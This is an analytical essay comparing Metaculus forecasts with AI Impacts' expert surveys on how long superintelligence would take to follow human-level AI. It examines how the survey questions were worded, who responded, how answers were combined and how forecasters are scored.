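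Metaculus also averages its users' distributions, so it would be fairer to compare its forecast with the researchers' mean than with their median. AI Impacts' summaries don't include a mean for this question, but the 2016 quartiles set an upper limit on it. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less for two years, half gave 10% or less and three quarters gave 25% or less. Even if everyone in the top quarter had answered 100%, the mean could not have been above 34%. Using the mean would therefore narrow the difference at two years but couldn't remove it.

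Müller and Bostrom reported a mean probability of 19% that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and 62% that it would within thirty. Fitting a curve to these two points gives a median gap of 14 or 15 years, still about six times the Metaculus figure.

### The difference in starting points

The disagreement is probably larger than these numbers suggest, because weak AGI is a much lower bar than HLMI. If both groups had the same endpoint in mind, the Metaculus period would include the researchers' period plus the time from weak AGI to HLMI. Metaculus users should then give superintelligence within two years a lower chance than the researchers' 10%, but their figure is more than four times as high.

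In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters' median dates for weak AGI and for the more demanding general AI system were more than five years apart, which gives a rough idea of the extra time. Adding five or six years to the researchers' 17 to 19 gives 22 to 25 years from weak AGI, nine or ten times the Metaculus median.

The endpoints have the opposite effect, because an AI that matches the best humans at every task is already close to HLMI. If Metaculus forecasters take their question literally, the two groups could agree about everything that happens after HLMI.

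Metaculus forecasters and the surveyed researchers would still disagree about timing. Added together, the Metaculus medians put the first superintelligent AI in about 2030, while the 2024 ESPAI round gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the literal reading, the disagreement is about how fast AI will reach the level of the best humans, but if "superintelligent" is read more loosely to mean far beyond any human, it is about takeoff. Nobody has asked Metaculus users which they meant, but the word suggests the looser reading.

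One blogger's estimates show how much the endpoint can matter to a single person. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander starts from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs, which is harder than weak AGI and easier than HLMI. He gives two distributions for what follows:

| Endpoint | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
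| AI that could advance technology by a century in one year, given its own labs and factories | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The first row is not far from the Metaculus quartiles of 8 months, two and a half years and ten years. The second row, interpolated in the same way as the Metaculus forecast, gives a 25% chance within two years and 67% within thirty, which is fairly close to the researchers' 60%. Alexander's forecast therefore looks rather like the Metaculus one for the first endpoint and more like the AI researchers' for the second. Some of the disagreement between the two groups could also come from the difference in endpoints, though his 25% at two years is well above the researchers' 10%.

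ESPAI's starting point, HLMI, also leaves out part of what people usually mean by takeoff. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave a 50% chance of a machine researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years, and of HLMI within 24. If AI starts to speed up its own development once it can do research at that level, the acceleration would begin several years before HLMI. Progress should then already be fast when HLMI arrives, which makes a 10% chance of superintelligence within the next two years look low. That estimate could still be defensible if the last tasks to be automated, such as skilled manual work, don't get much easier when research speeds up.

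There is a hint in the same survey that researchers expect at least one field to move quickly. They gave even odds of AI solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, which is three years after their date for HLMI. Solving a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades would be a step toward being vastly better than them at mathematics, though it would not show that AI had got there.

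### The October 2025 puzzle

The Metaculus forecasts also seem to contradict each other. In late October 2025, the median date for the first general AI system was 68 months after the median for weak AGI on Anthony's question. But the median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence was only 33 months, which would put superintelligence in mid-2030. An AI that matches the best humans at every task would also pass the tests for a general AI system, so superintelligence should not come first.

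Part of the mismatch may arise because different people answered, since far fewer had forecast on the gap than on the general AI system. People who choose to forecast the arrival of superintelligence may expect faster progress than other users. Their views would not need to be extreme, because the lower quartile for the general AI system was October 2028 and a little over a third of the probability was on dates before mid-2030. If they expected only somewhat faster progress than the rest, they could consistently forecast a general AI system by 2029 and superintelligence in 2030.

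The robotics requirement may explain some of it too. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of Metaculus and prediction market forecasts from early 2025, lists the tests a general AI system must pass: average 90% on a large exam covering many academic subjects, solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, and pass a robotics test. According to the post, robotics was probably the hardest part, and an AI able to do all purely intellectual work might arrive first. Forecasters who think of superintelligence as software could therefore expect it before a general AI system, but only if they ignore the words "any task" in the superintelligence question.

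The third explanation is arithmetic. The median of a sum is usually not the sum of the medians, especially when both quantities have long upper tails. In late October 2025, the quartiles that Metaculus published for weak AGI were April 2026 and May 2031, with a median of September 2027. Those dates were about 5, 67 and 23 months away. The quartiles for the gap were about 9 and 135 months, and the median was 33. As a crude approximation, suppose that each of the three values is equally likely in both cases, and that the wait for weak AGI reveals nothing about the gap that follows. The total number of months until superintelligence is then:

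| | Gap of 9 months | Gap of 33 months | Gap of 135 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI in 5 months | 14 | 38 | 140 |
| Weak AGI in 23 months | 32 | 56 | 158 |
| Weak AGI in 67 months | 76 | 100 | 202 |

Adding the two medians gives 56 months, the number in the centre of the table. But the median of the nine totals is 76 months, 20 months longer, which puts superintelligence in early 2032. The long gaps in the right-hand column delay it much more than the short ones bring it forward. Repeating the calculation with more of the distribution than the quartiles gives about 2033, close to the median for the general AI system.

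That calculation assumes the wait for weak AGI and the gap after it are independent, and they probably aren't. Someone who expects a long wait because progress is slow should also expect a long gap. If the two always went together, only the diagonal of the table (14, 56 and 202 months) would be possible, and the median would be 56 months. These forecasts therefore imply a median date for superintelligence between mid-2030 and about 2033, depending on how closely forecasters link the two.

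So the October 2025 figures don't prove that anyone held contradictory beliefs. But even under the assumption most favourable to Metaculus, they oddly imply that superintelligence and the first general AI system will arrive at about the same time. Forecasters may believe that a system able to pass the harder tests would already be superintelligent, particularly if robots are the last obstacle. More likely, most of them never compared the questions.

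The mismatch is also several years old. In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one person noticed that Metaculus forecasts put 11 years between weak and general AI but only about ten months between the first AGI and superintelligence. Someone replied that people had pointed out this inconsistency in the site's answers at least twice before, and that it "still hasn't corrected itself". Another post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, recorded a gap of about eight years between weak AGI and AGI.

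Metaculus users have little incentive to correct the mismatch. The site scores each question separately, so they can't profit from it as a trader on Manifold could. Even so, the mismatch had shrunk to about ten months by October 2026, which skewed distributions could easily explain.

### Fast, slow or not within thirty years

The converted figures show how each group divides its probability among takeoffs of different lengths. The Metaculus column uses the July 2025 forecast, and the rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

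| Length of gap | Metaculus forecasters, from weak AGI | Median researcher, from HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 32% | about 5% |
| One to two years | 13% | about 5% |
| Two to thirty years | 38% | 50% |
| More than thirty years, or never | 16% | 40% |

The researchers' share for less than one year comes from extending the bell curve below two years, where ESPAI has no data. It can't be more than 10%, the share for two years, since anything that happens within one year also happens within two.

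A gap of less than a year would leave little time to find and correct mistakes. Chan and colleagues point out that training runs can take three months or more. If each generation of AI needed a three-month run, a year would have room for four generations, and developers would have to notice and fix a problem in one before starting the next. They also warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and expertise to find problems. Some safeguards, such as defences against hacking, could speed up along with AI, but others can't. AI might help design a vaccine in days, but somebody would still have to manufacture it, ship it and inject it into people one at a time.

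Metaculus forecasters put about a third of their probability on that situation. They put more on gaps of two to thirty years, and 54% on all gaps longer than two years. So it would be wrong to say they expect a fast takeoff, although they consider one quite likely. The gap is also measured from weak AGI, so some of the two-to-thirty-year gaps could include a long period of ordinary progress followed by a rapid jump. For example, a forecaster who expects weak AGI in 2027, slow improvement until 2034 and then superintelligence within six months would give a gap of about seven years, but most people would call that a fast takeoff.

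Researchers put much more weight on the last row. It combines several largely unrelated beliefs: that machines will improve slowly, that they will never be "vastly" better than people at some professions, and that governments will stop anyone from building them. ESPAI didn't ask respondents to choose between a gap of forty years and one that never ends, so we can't treat the 40% as the share expecting a slow takeoff.

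### Do researchers reject a fast takeoff?

The survey can be read as showing that researchers expect a slow takeoff. The median researcher thinks it 90% likely that two years after HLMI, no machine will be vastly better than humans at all professions. The median gap of 17 to 19 years is also slow by almost any definition.

Researchers also don't seem to reach this view by denying that AI can improve itself. In Cybernews' October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 26.2% thought that AI could already help to build better versions of itself with little human involvement, and another 21.4% expected this within two years, according to Playtech. Yet 69.6% thought that superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough, as Alliancy reports. These shares add up to 117%, so at least 17 of the 103 must think both that AI can improve itself now or within two years and that superintelligence needs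 a breakthrough. They may think self-improvement will run into limits that only a new idea can overcome. Or they may expect self-improving AI to find the breakthrough, in which case they could still believe in a fast takeoff.

But 10% can also be read as a large chance. The researchers' estimate of the chance of vastly better machines also rises quickly after the second year, to roughly a quarter within five years. Even if they are right, a government that needed five years to build the institutions to deal with superintelligence, and waited for HLMI before starting, would be too late about one time in four. On the Metaculus forecast, a government that waited for weak AGI would be too late more than 60% of the time.

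These two readings are compatible because the first is about what researchers think will probably happen and the second is about which possibilities they take seriously. A person can think a fast takeoff unlikely and still want to prepare for it, just as most people who insure their house don't expect it to burn down. The 10% is therefore not evidence that experts have dismissed the idea.

The 10% answer is low compared with what Chan and colleagues' calculation of the feedback loop implies. They cite estimates of how much AI software improves with extra research effort. If those estimates held after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Someone who accepted this calculation would give far more than 10% to vastly better machines within two years of HLMI, and more than the median researcher's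 20% to a dramatic speed-up in technology. The low answers suggest that most researchers expect something to get in the way, such as limited computing power, slow experiments, or companies that take years to hand research over to machines. The survey can't show which, because AI Impacts asked for probabilities but not reasons.

### How commentators have used the figures

People who expect a short gap have tended to cite Metaculus. *Superintelligence*, an archive page of passages from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, includes several examples. In a 2022 post, Alexander wrote that Metaculus forecasts put AGI in 2029 and superintelligence 41 months later, which he gave as a reason why even 2050 no longer seemed "like a very real year". In another post, he wrote that Metaculus forecasts put superintelligence "very shortly after human-level intelligence", and that the best models he had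 seen implied the same.

That second description goes further than the forecast, because weak AGI falls well short of human-level intelligence in most people's sense. A gap of 41 months is also short only by comparison. In an analysis quoted in the archive, Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a best guess of 1 to 12 months from AGI to superintelligence. His AGI can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, so his starting point is much later than weak AGI. His guess falls within the shortest third of the gaps in the July 2025 Metaculus forecast, so Metaculus doesn't support it as a central estimate.

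The ESPAI figures have been criticized more harshly. The commentary *AI Impacts Survey*, which called the 10% senseless, suggests that respondents never tried to picture the years after HLMI and assumed "things will be normal and develop at normal pace". If so, the 10% reveals little about their views on takeoff. But in answer to a companion question, the median researcher gave an 80% chance that technology would be advancing dramatically faster within thirty years of HLMI, which doesn't fit with expecting a normal world. A better guess is that many of them expect a transformation that takes one or two decades and find it hard to believe in one that takes a year or two.

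## How far can these estimates be trusted?

The ESPAI medians are probably a fair record of how published AI researchers answer one particular question about the gap. Those answers may not reflect settled beliefs, because a different form of the question might have halved the implied gap. The Metaculus forecast comes from only a few hundred people, none of whom has gained or lost anything by it so far. Nobody can yet check either estimate against the actual gap.

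### Who ignored the invitation

Of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, 17% responded in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. If those who didn't respond hold different views from those who did, the medians are biased, and collecting more replies from the same kind of people would not correct them.

A modest difference between respondents and non-respondents could move the median. Suppose 40% of respondents put the chance of vastly better machines within two years of HLMI above 10%, which the 2016 quartiles allow. With a 15% response rate, the median for everyone contacted would be above 10% if about 52% of non-respondents would have given more than 10%, 12 points more than among respondents.

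Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, responds to this objection in AI Impacts' methodology FAQ by arguing that the response rate is normal. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. A similar-sized survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. Even the 2024 rate is unremarkable by that standard, but a normal response rate doesn't rule out a biased sample.

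Her evidence about why people take part is more useful. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so it was hard for anyone to accept or decline because of their views on superintelligence. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. The combinations of logos all got similar response rates. In the 2023 survey, 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

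The 2022 round had a lower completion rate, at 73%, but the median estimates of the gap were the same in both rounds, so drop-out probably didn't affect them much.

In the FAQ, Grace mainly defends the survey's figures on human extinction, because critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Her best reply is that the median stays at 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts has not published the same check for the question about the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

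Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare random samples of 369 responders and 589 non-responders from 2023. People working in industry were 61% as common among responders as among non-responders, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link with answers about HLMI. The main exception was that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The comparison doesn't show how such a sample would have changed the estimated time from HLMI to superintelligence.

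### The missing company researchers

Portfolio reports that the organisers think the 2024 round had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, and there is some evidence that those researchers expect a faster takeoff. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from these companies and from universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. But 25 interviews are too few to measure the difference across the field, and the disagreement was about explosive growth in general, not the number of years from HLMI to superintelligence.

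Including more company researchers might not change the median. Suppose they make up 2% of the sample but should make up 10%, and all of them put the two-year chance above 10%. If 40% of the whole sample gave more than 10%, as before, weighting company researchers correctly would raise that share to about 45%, and the median would still be 10%.

Company researchers may deserve more weight than their numbers suggest, because they work with systems that outsiders haven't seen, but they may also have a professional interest in believing that their work will succeed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which could skew the estimates towards fast progress. Giving company researchers too little weight could skew them the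 other way. Nobody has measured either bias for the gap question.

### How much thought went into the answers

Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to when HLMI would be developed, and only 7.6% said "a great deal". They present this as good news because it means people with a strong interest in the subject did not dominate the survey.

This is also a reason to trust the answers less. If the share was the same among the 281 people who gave a two-year estimate of the gap in 2023, only about 21 of them had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. The gap question is about what happens after that, which presumably even fewer had considered.

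On at least one subject, people who had thought a lot about the question gave different answers from those who had thought little. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 9%, compared with 5% for the other group. This doesn't show that thinking changed their minds, since people who are already worried may think about it more.

### How the question is put

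The survey's results are the clearest evidence that wording affects the estimates. HLMI and FAOL sound almost the same, but in 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

Some of the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts may come from differences in the instructions and the preceding questions. For HLMI, respondents were told to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", but they were not told this for FAOL. Before the FAOL question, they had to estimate when machines could do the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs.

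Of those four jobs, AI researcher is especially important for the gap because an intelligence explosion depends on automating AI research. In 2023 respondents gave a later 50% date for automating that job than for HLMI, although HLMI means that machines can do every task, including everything an AI researcher does. A respondent who imagines that AI research will still need people when HLMI arrives has a good reason to think superintelligence within two years unlikely, but the definition of HLMI excludes that scenario.

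The organisers also randomly assigned each respondent to one of two forms of the date questions. The fixed-years form asked how likely an outcome was within a given number of years, and the other asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Grace and colleagues' combined estimate of the time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years for the fixed-years group and 17 years for the other group.

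The same factor of two appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski published in his reanalysis of the 2023 survey:

| Chance of HLMI | Median answer when asked for a probability | Median answer when asked for a time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | within 10 years | 5 years |
| 50% | within 40 years | 20 years |

Because the organisers assigned the forms at random, the difference can't come from who answered. The fixed-years framing also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

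Researchers were asked about the gap only in the fixed-years form, so their answers may lean long too. The median researcher says 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. If the effect were the same size here, that researcher would have given 10% within one year and 60% within fifteen when asked for times instead. The implied median gap would then be nine or ten years, down from 17 to 19, and the chance of superintelligence within two years would be roughly 20%, up from 10%.

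That would explain only part of the disagreement between researchers and Metaculus forecasters, who draw a curve over possible lengths of time and are not given a fixed deadline. Nine or ten years is still nearly four times the Metaculus median of July 2025, and 20% is still less than half the chance Metaculus forecasters gave for superintelligence within two years of human-level AI.

The correction might not apply to the gap, though. Respondents may treat the times in a question as a hint about which answers are reasonable. Questions about 10, 20 and 40 years could make HLMI seem distant, and a question about two years could make a very short gap seem more plausible. In that case the 10% might be too high.

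AI Impacts generally responds to complaints about framing by saying that it tests for the problem and reports it openly. Before a survey, it asks test respondents to talk through what each question means to them. It also gives different people different versions of the same question and combines the answers. This method works for the HLMI date but not for the gap, because the gap question has only one version.

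Grace and colleagues also mention a far larger framing effect, found in a study by Ezra Karger and others. College graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The people who gave the lower estimates had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had answered in the form "1 in X".

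Even if ordinary percentages can be that misleading, researchers who wrote 10% probably didn't mean something much smaller. The FAQ makes a similar case for the 5% extinction figure. Someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5, and this argument is even stronger for 10%.

In 2016 a quarter of respondents gave a chance of 1% or less that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is one in a million look almost the same in the data. Grace says she wouldn't be surprised if many similarly low answers to the extinction question really meant a tiny fraction of a percent.

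### How analysts combine the answers

The HLMI date also depends on how analysts fit curves to people's answers and combine them. Adamczewski changed several of these steps to see how much they mattered. He used curves that pass exactly through all three of a person's answers, and he took the median of the probabilities instead of the mean used in the original analysis. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight because he considered them two framings of the same question.

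| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' method, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Both rows come from the same survey, but the 50% date is 26 years later in the second row. The shape of the curves made almost no difference to the combined result, even though some of the original fits were poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Choosing between the mean and the median mattered much more, but Adamczewski says he has "very low" confidence that the median is better.

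Pooling the two questions is also debatable, because it answers a question no respondent was asked. He pools them because he thinks readers otherwise see only one of the two dates. Of the seven articles he found that cited the survey's HLMI or FAOL results, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the FAOL date.

The gap figures don't rely on curves, but they do depend on using the median. In Adamczewski's comparisons, the median tended to be lower than the mean in the early years and higher in the later ones. Müller and Bostrom's gap answers followed the same pattern, so the mean answer in ESPAI is probably above 10% for within two years and may be below 60% for within thirty.

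Some forecasting specialists prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, the ordinary average only falls to about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1%. For the two-year gap question, where many people gave very low answers, this method would probably produce a figure well below the ordinary mean. It also fails if anyone answers 0%, because that one answer makes the whole group's figure zero. Adamczewski ran into a similar problem with the dates and didn't use the method for his main result.

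Sampling error matters less than any of these choices. The 95% confidence interval for the median spans about 12 percentiles of the 281 answers, and it would have spanned about four if all 2,778 respondents had answered the gap question. A narrower interval would not correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents, or for the effect of the question's wording.

Adamczewski also points out that the narrow band around the HLMI curve in the published chart shows how precisely the survey measured the average. A casual reader might mistake it for the range of expert opinion, which is far wider. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

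### What Metaculus forecasters stand to gain

Metaculus, unlike ESPAI, rewards accuracy. A forecaster's score depends on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 25% chance of a short gap, a 50% chance of a medium one and a 25% chance of a long one. If she reports those numbers, her expected score is about −1.04. If she instead reports 80% for a short gap and 10% for each of the others, it falls to about −1.78. Her expected score is highest when she reports what she believes.

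However, forecasters get no reward from the scoring until the question resolves, and the final deadline for that is 2200. If weak AGI arrives next year and superintelligence follows on the crowd's schedule, Metaculus could score everyone in about 2030. A forecaster who expects a forty-year gap would expect to wait until the late 2060s. Forecasters who expect a short gap therefore have the most reason to take the question seriously, which could bias the forecast towards short gaps even if everyone answers honestly. On the other hand, anyone who expects superintelligence in 2030 may not care much about their leaderboard position afterwards.

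The spot score on this Metaculus question weakens the incentive further, because it judges only the forecasts that stood on 31 December 2021, one day after the question opened. Nobody who joined later can improve that score. Metaculus's ordinary score averages over the time a question is open, so it does reward people who revise their forecasts early and correctly, but only once the question resolves.

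The scoring also gives forecasters no reason to think carefully about very long gaps. Everything above 600 months counts as one outcome, so a forecaster who is sure the gap will be sixty years would get the same score as one who is sure superintelligence will never arrive.

The best defence of the Metaculus forecast is that people don't forecast only for points. Many of the forecasters have probably practised on questions that resolved quickly and learned to express uncertainty well. The wide range in the combined forecast fits this, since careless guessers might well have been more confident. But skill at forecasting the next few months may not carry over to an event with no precedent.

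### How good have nearby forecasts been?

Grace and colleagues concede that experts in a subject are often poor at forecasting it, and that their respondents disagree too much for most of them to be close to the truth. They also point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. This works when people's errors are independent, because the high guesses then offset the low ones. If the fixed-years framing makes nearly everybody's estimates too long, the average will be too long as well, however many people are surveyed.

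The closest thing to a track record comes from forecasts of test scores. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score an AI system would get on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks, before the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

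The institute concluded that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. In an earlier study, it found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other tests, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY.

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks in percentages, because the set had only 15 problems. The experts' forecast of 14% was about two problems, and the actual 33% was five, so they were too low by about three. According to a note under the institute's post, the top four models had each solved just one problem when the panel answered, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to that total. The agreement with the three older tests is better evidence of a general tendency.

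Researchers' forecasts have also been too early, at least in the judgement of later respondents. ESPAI has asked about 18 specific tasks since 2016, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, and respondents in the later rounds gave later dates than the 2016 group for 15 of them. This may be partly habit. Respondents who are asked for a time answer in years from the present, so if people write "five years" in both 2016 and 2022, the forecast date moves six years later without anyone changing their mind.

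Neither result is easy to apply to the gap. Test scores show how fast AI is improving before it reaches human level, but the gap depends on how fast it improves afterwards, when AI systems may be doing the research. An expert who underestimated GPT-5.2 might have underestimated the speed of progress or only misjudged how close current systems were to solving those problems. Only the first mistake would be a reason to expect a shorter gap.

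Tests also leave out many things that could lengthen the gap. A system can raise its score on a programming test without anyone building a robot, running a clinical trial or persuading a hospital to use it. Being vastly better than humans at all professions may require some of that work, so forecasters who underestimate how fast test scores will rise might still expect the rest to happen too soon.

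A forecast can be hard to judge even after its date has passed. The 2016 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, which was the 90% likely outcome under that forecast. It would take many more 10% forecasts to show whether events that researchers give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. No forecasts of the time from HLMI to superintelligence have resolved.
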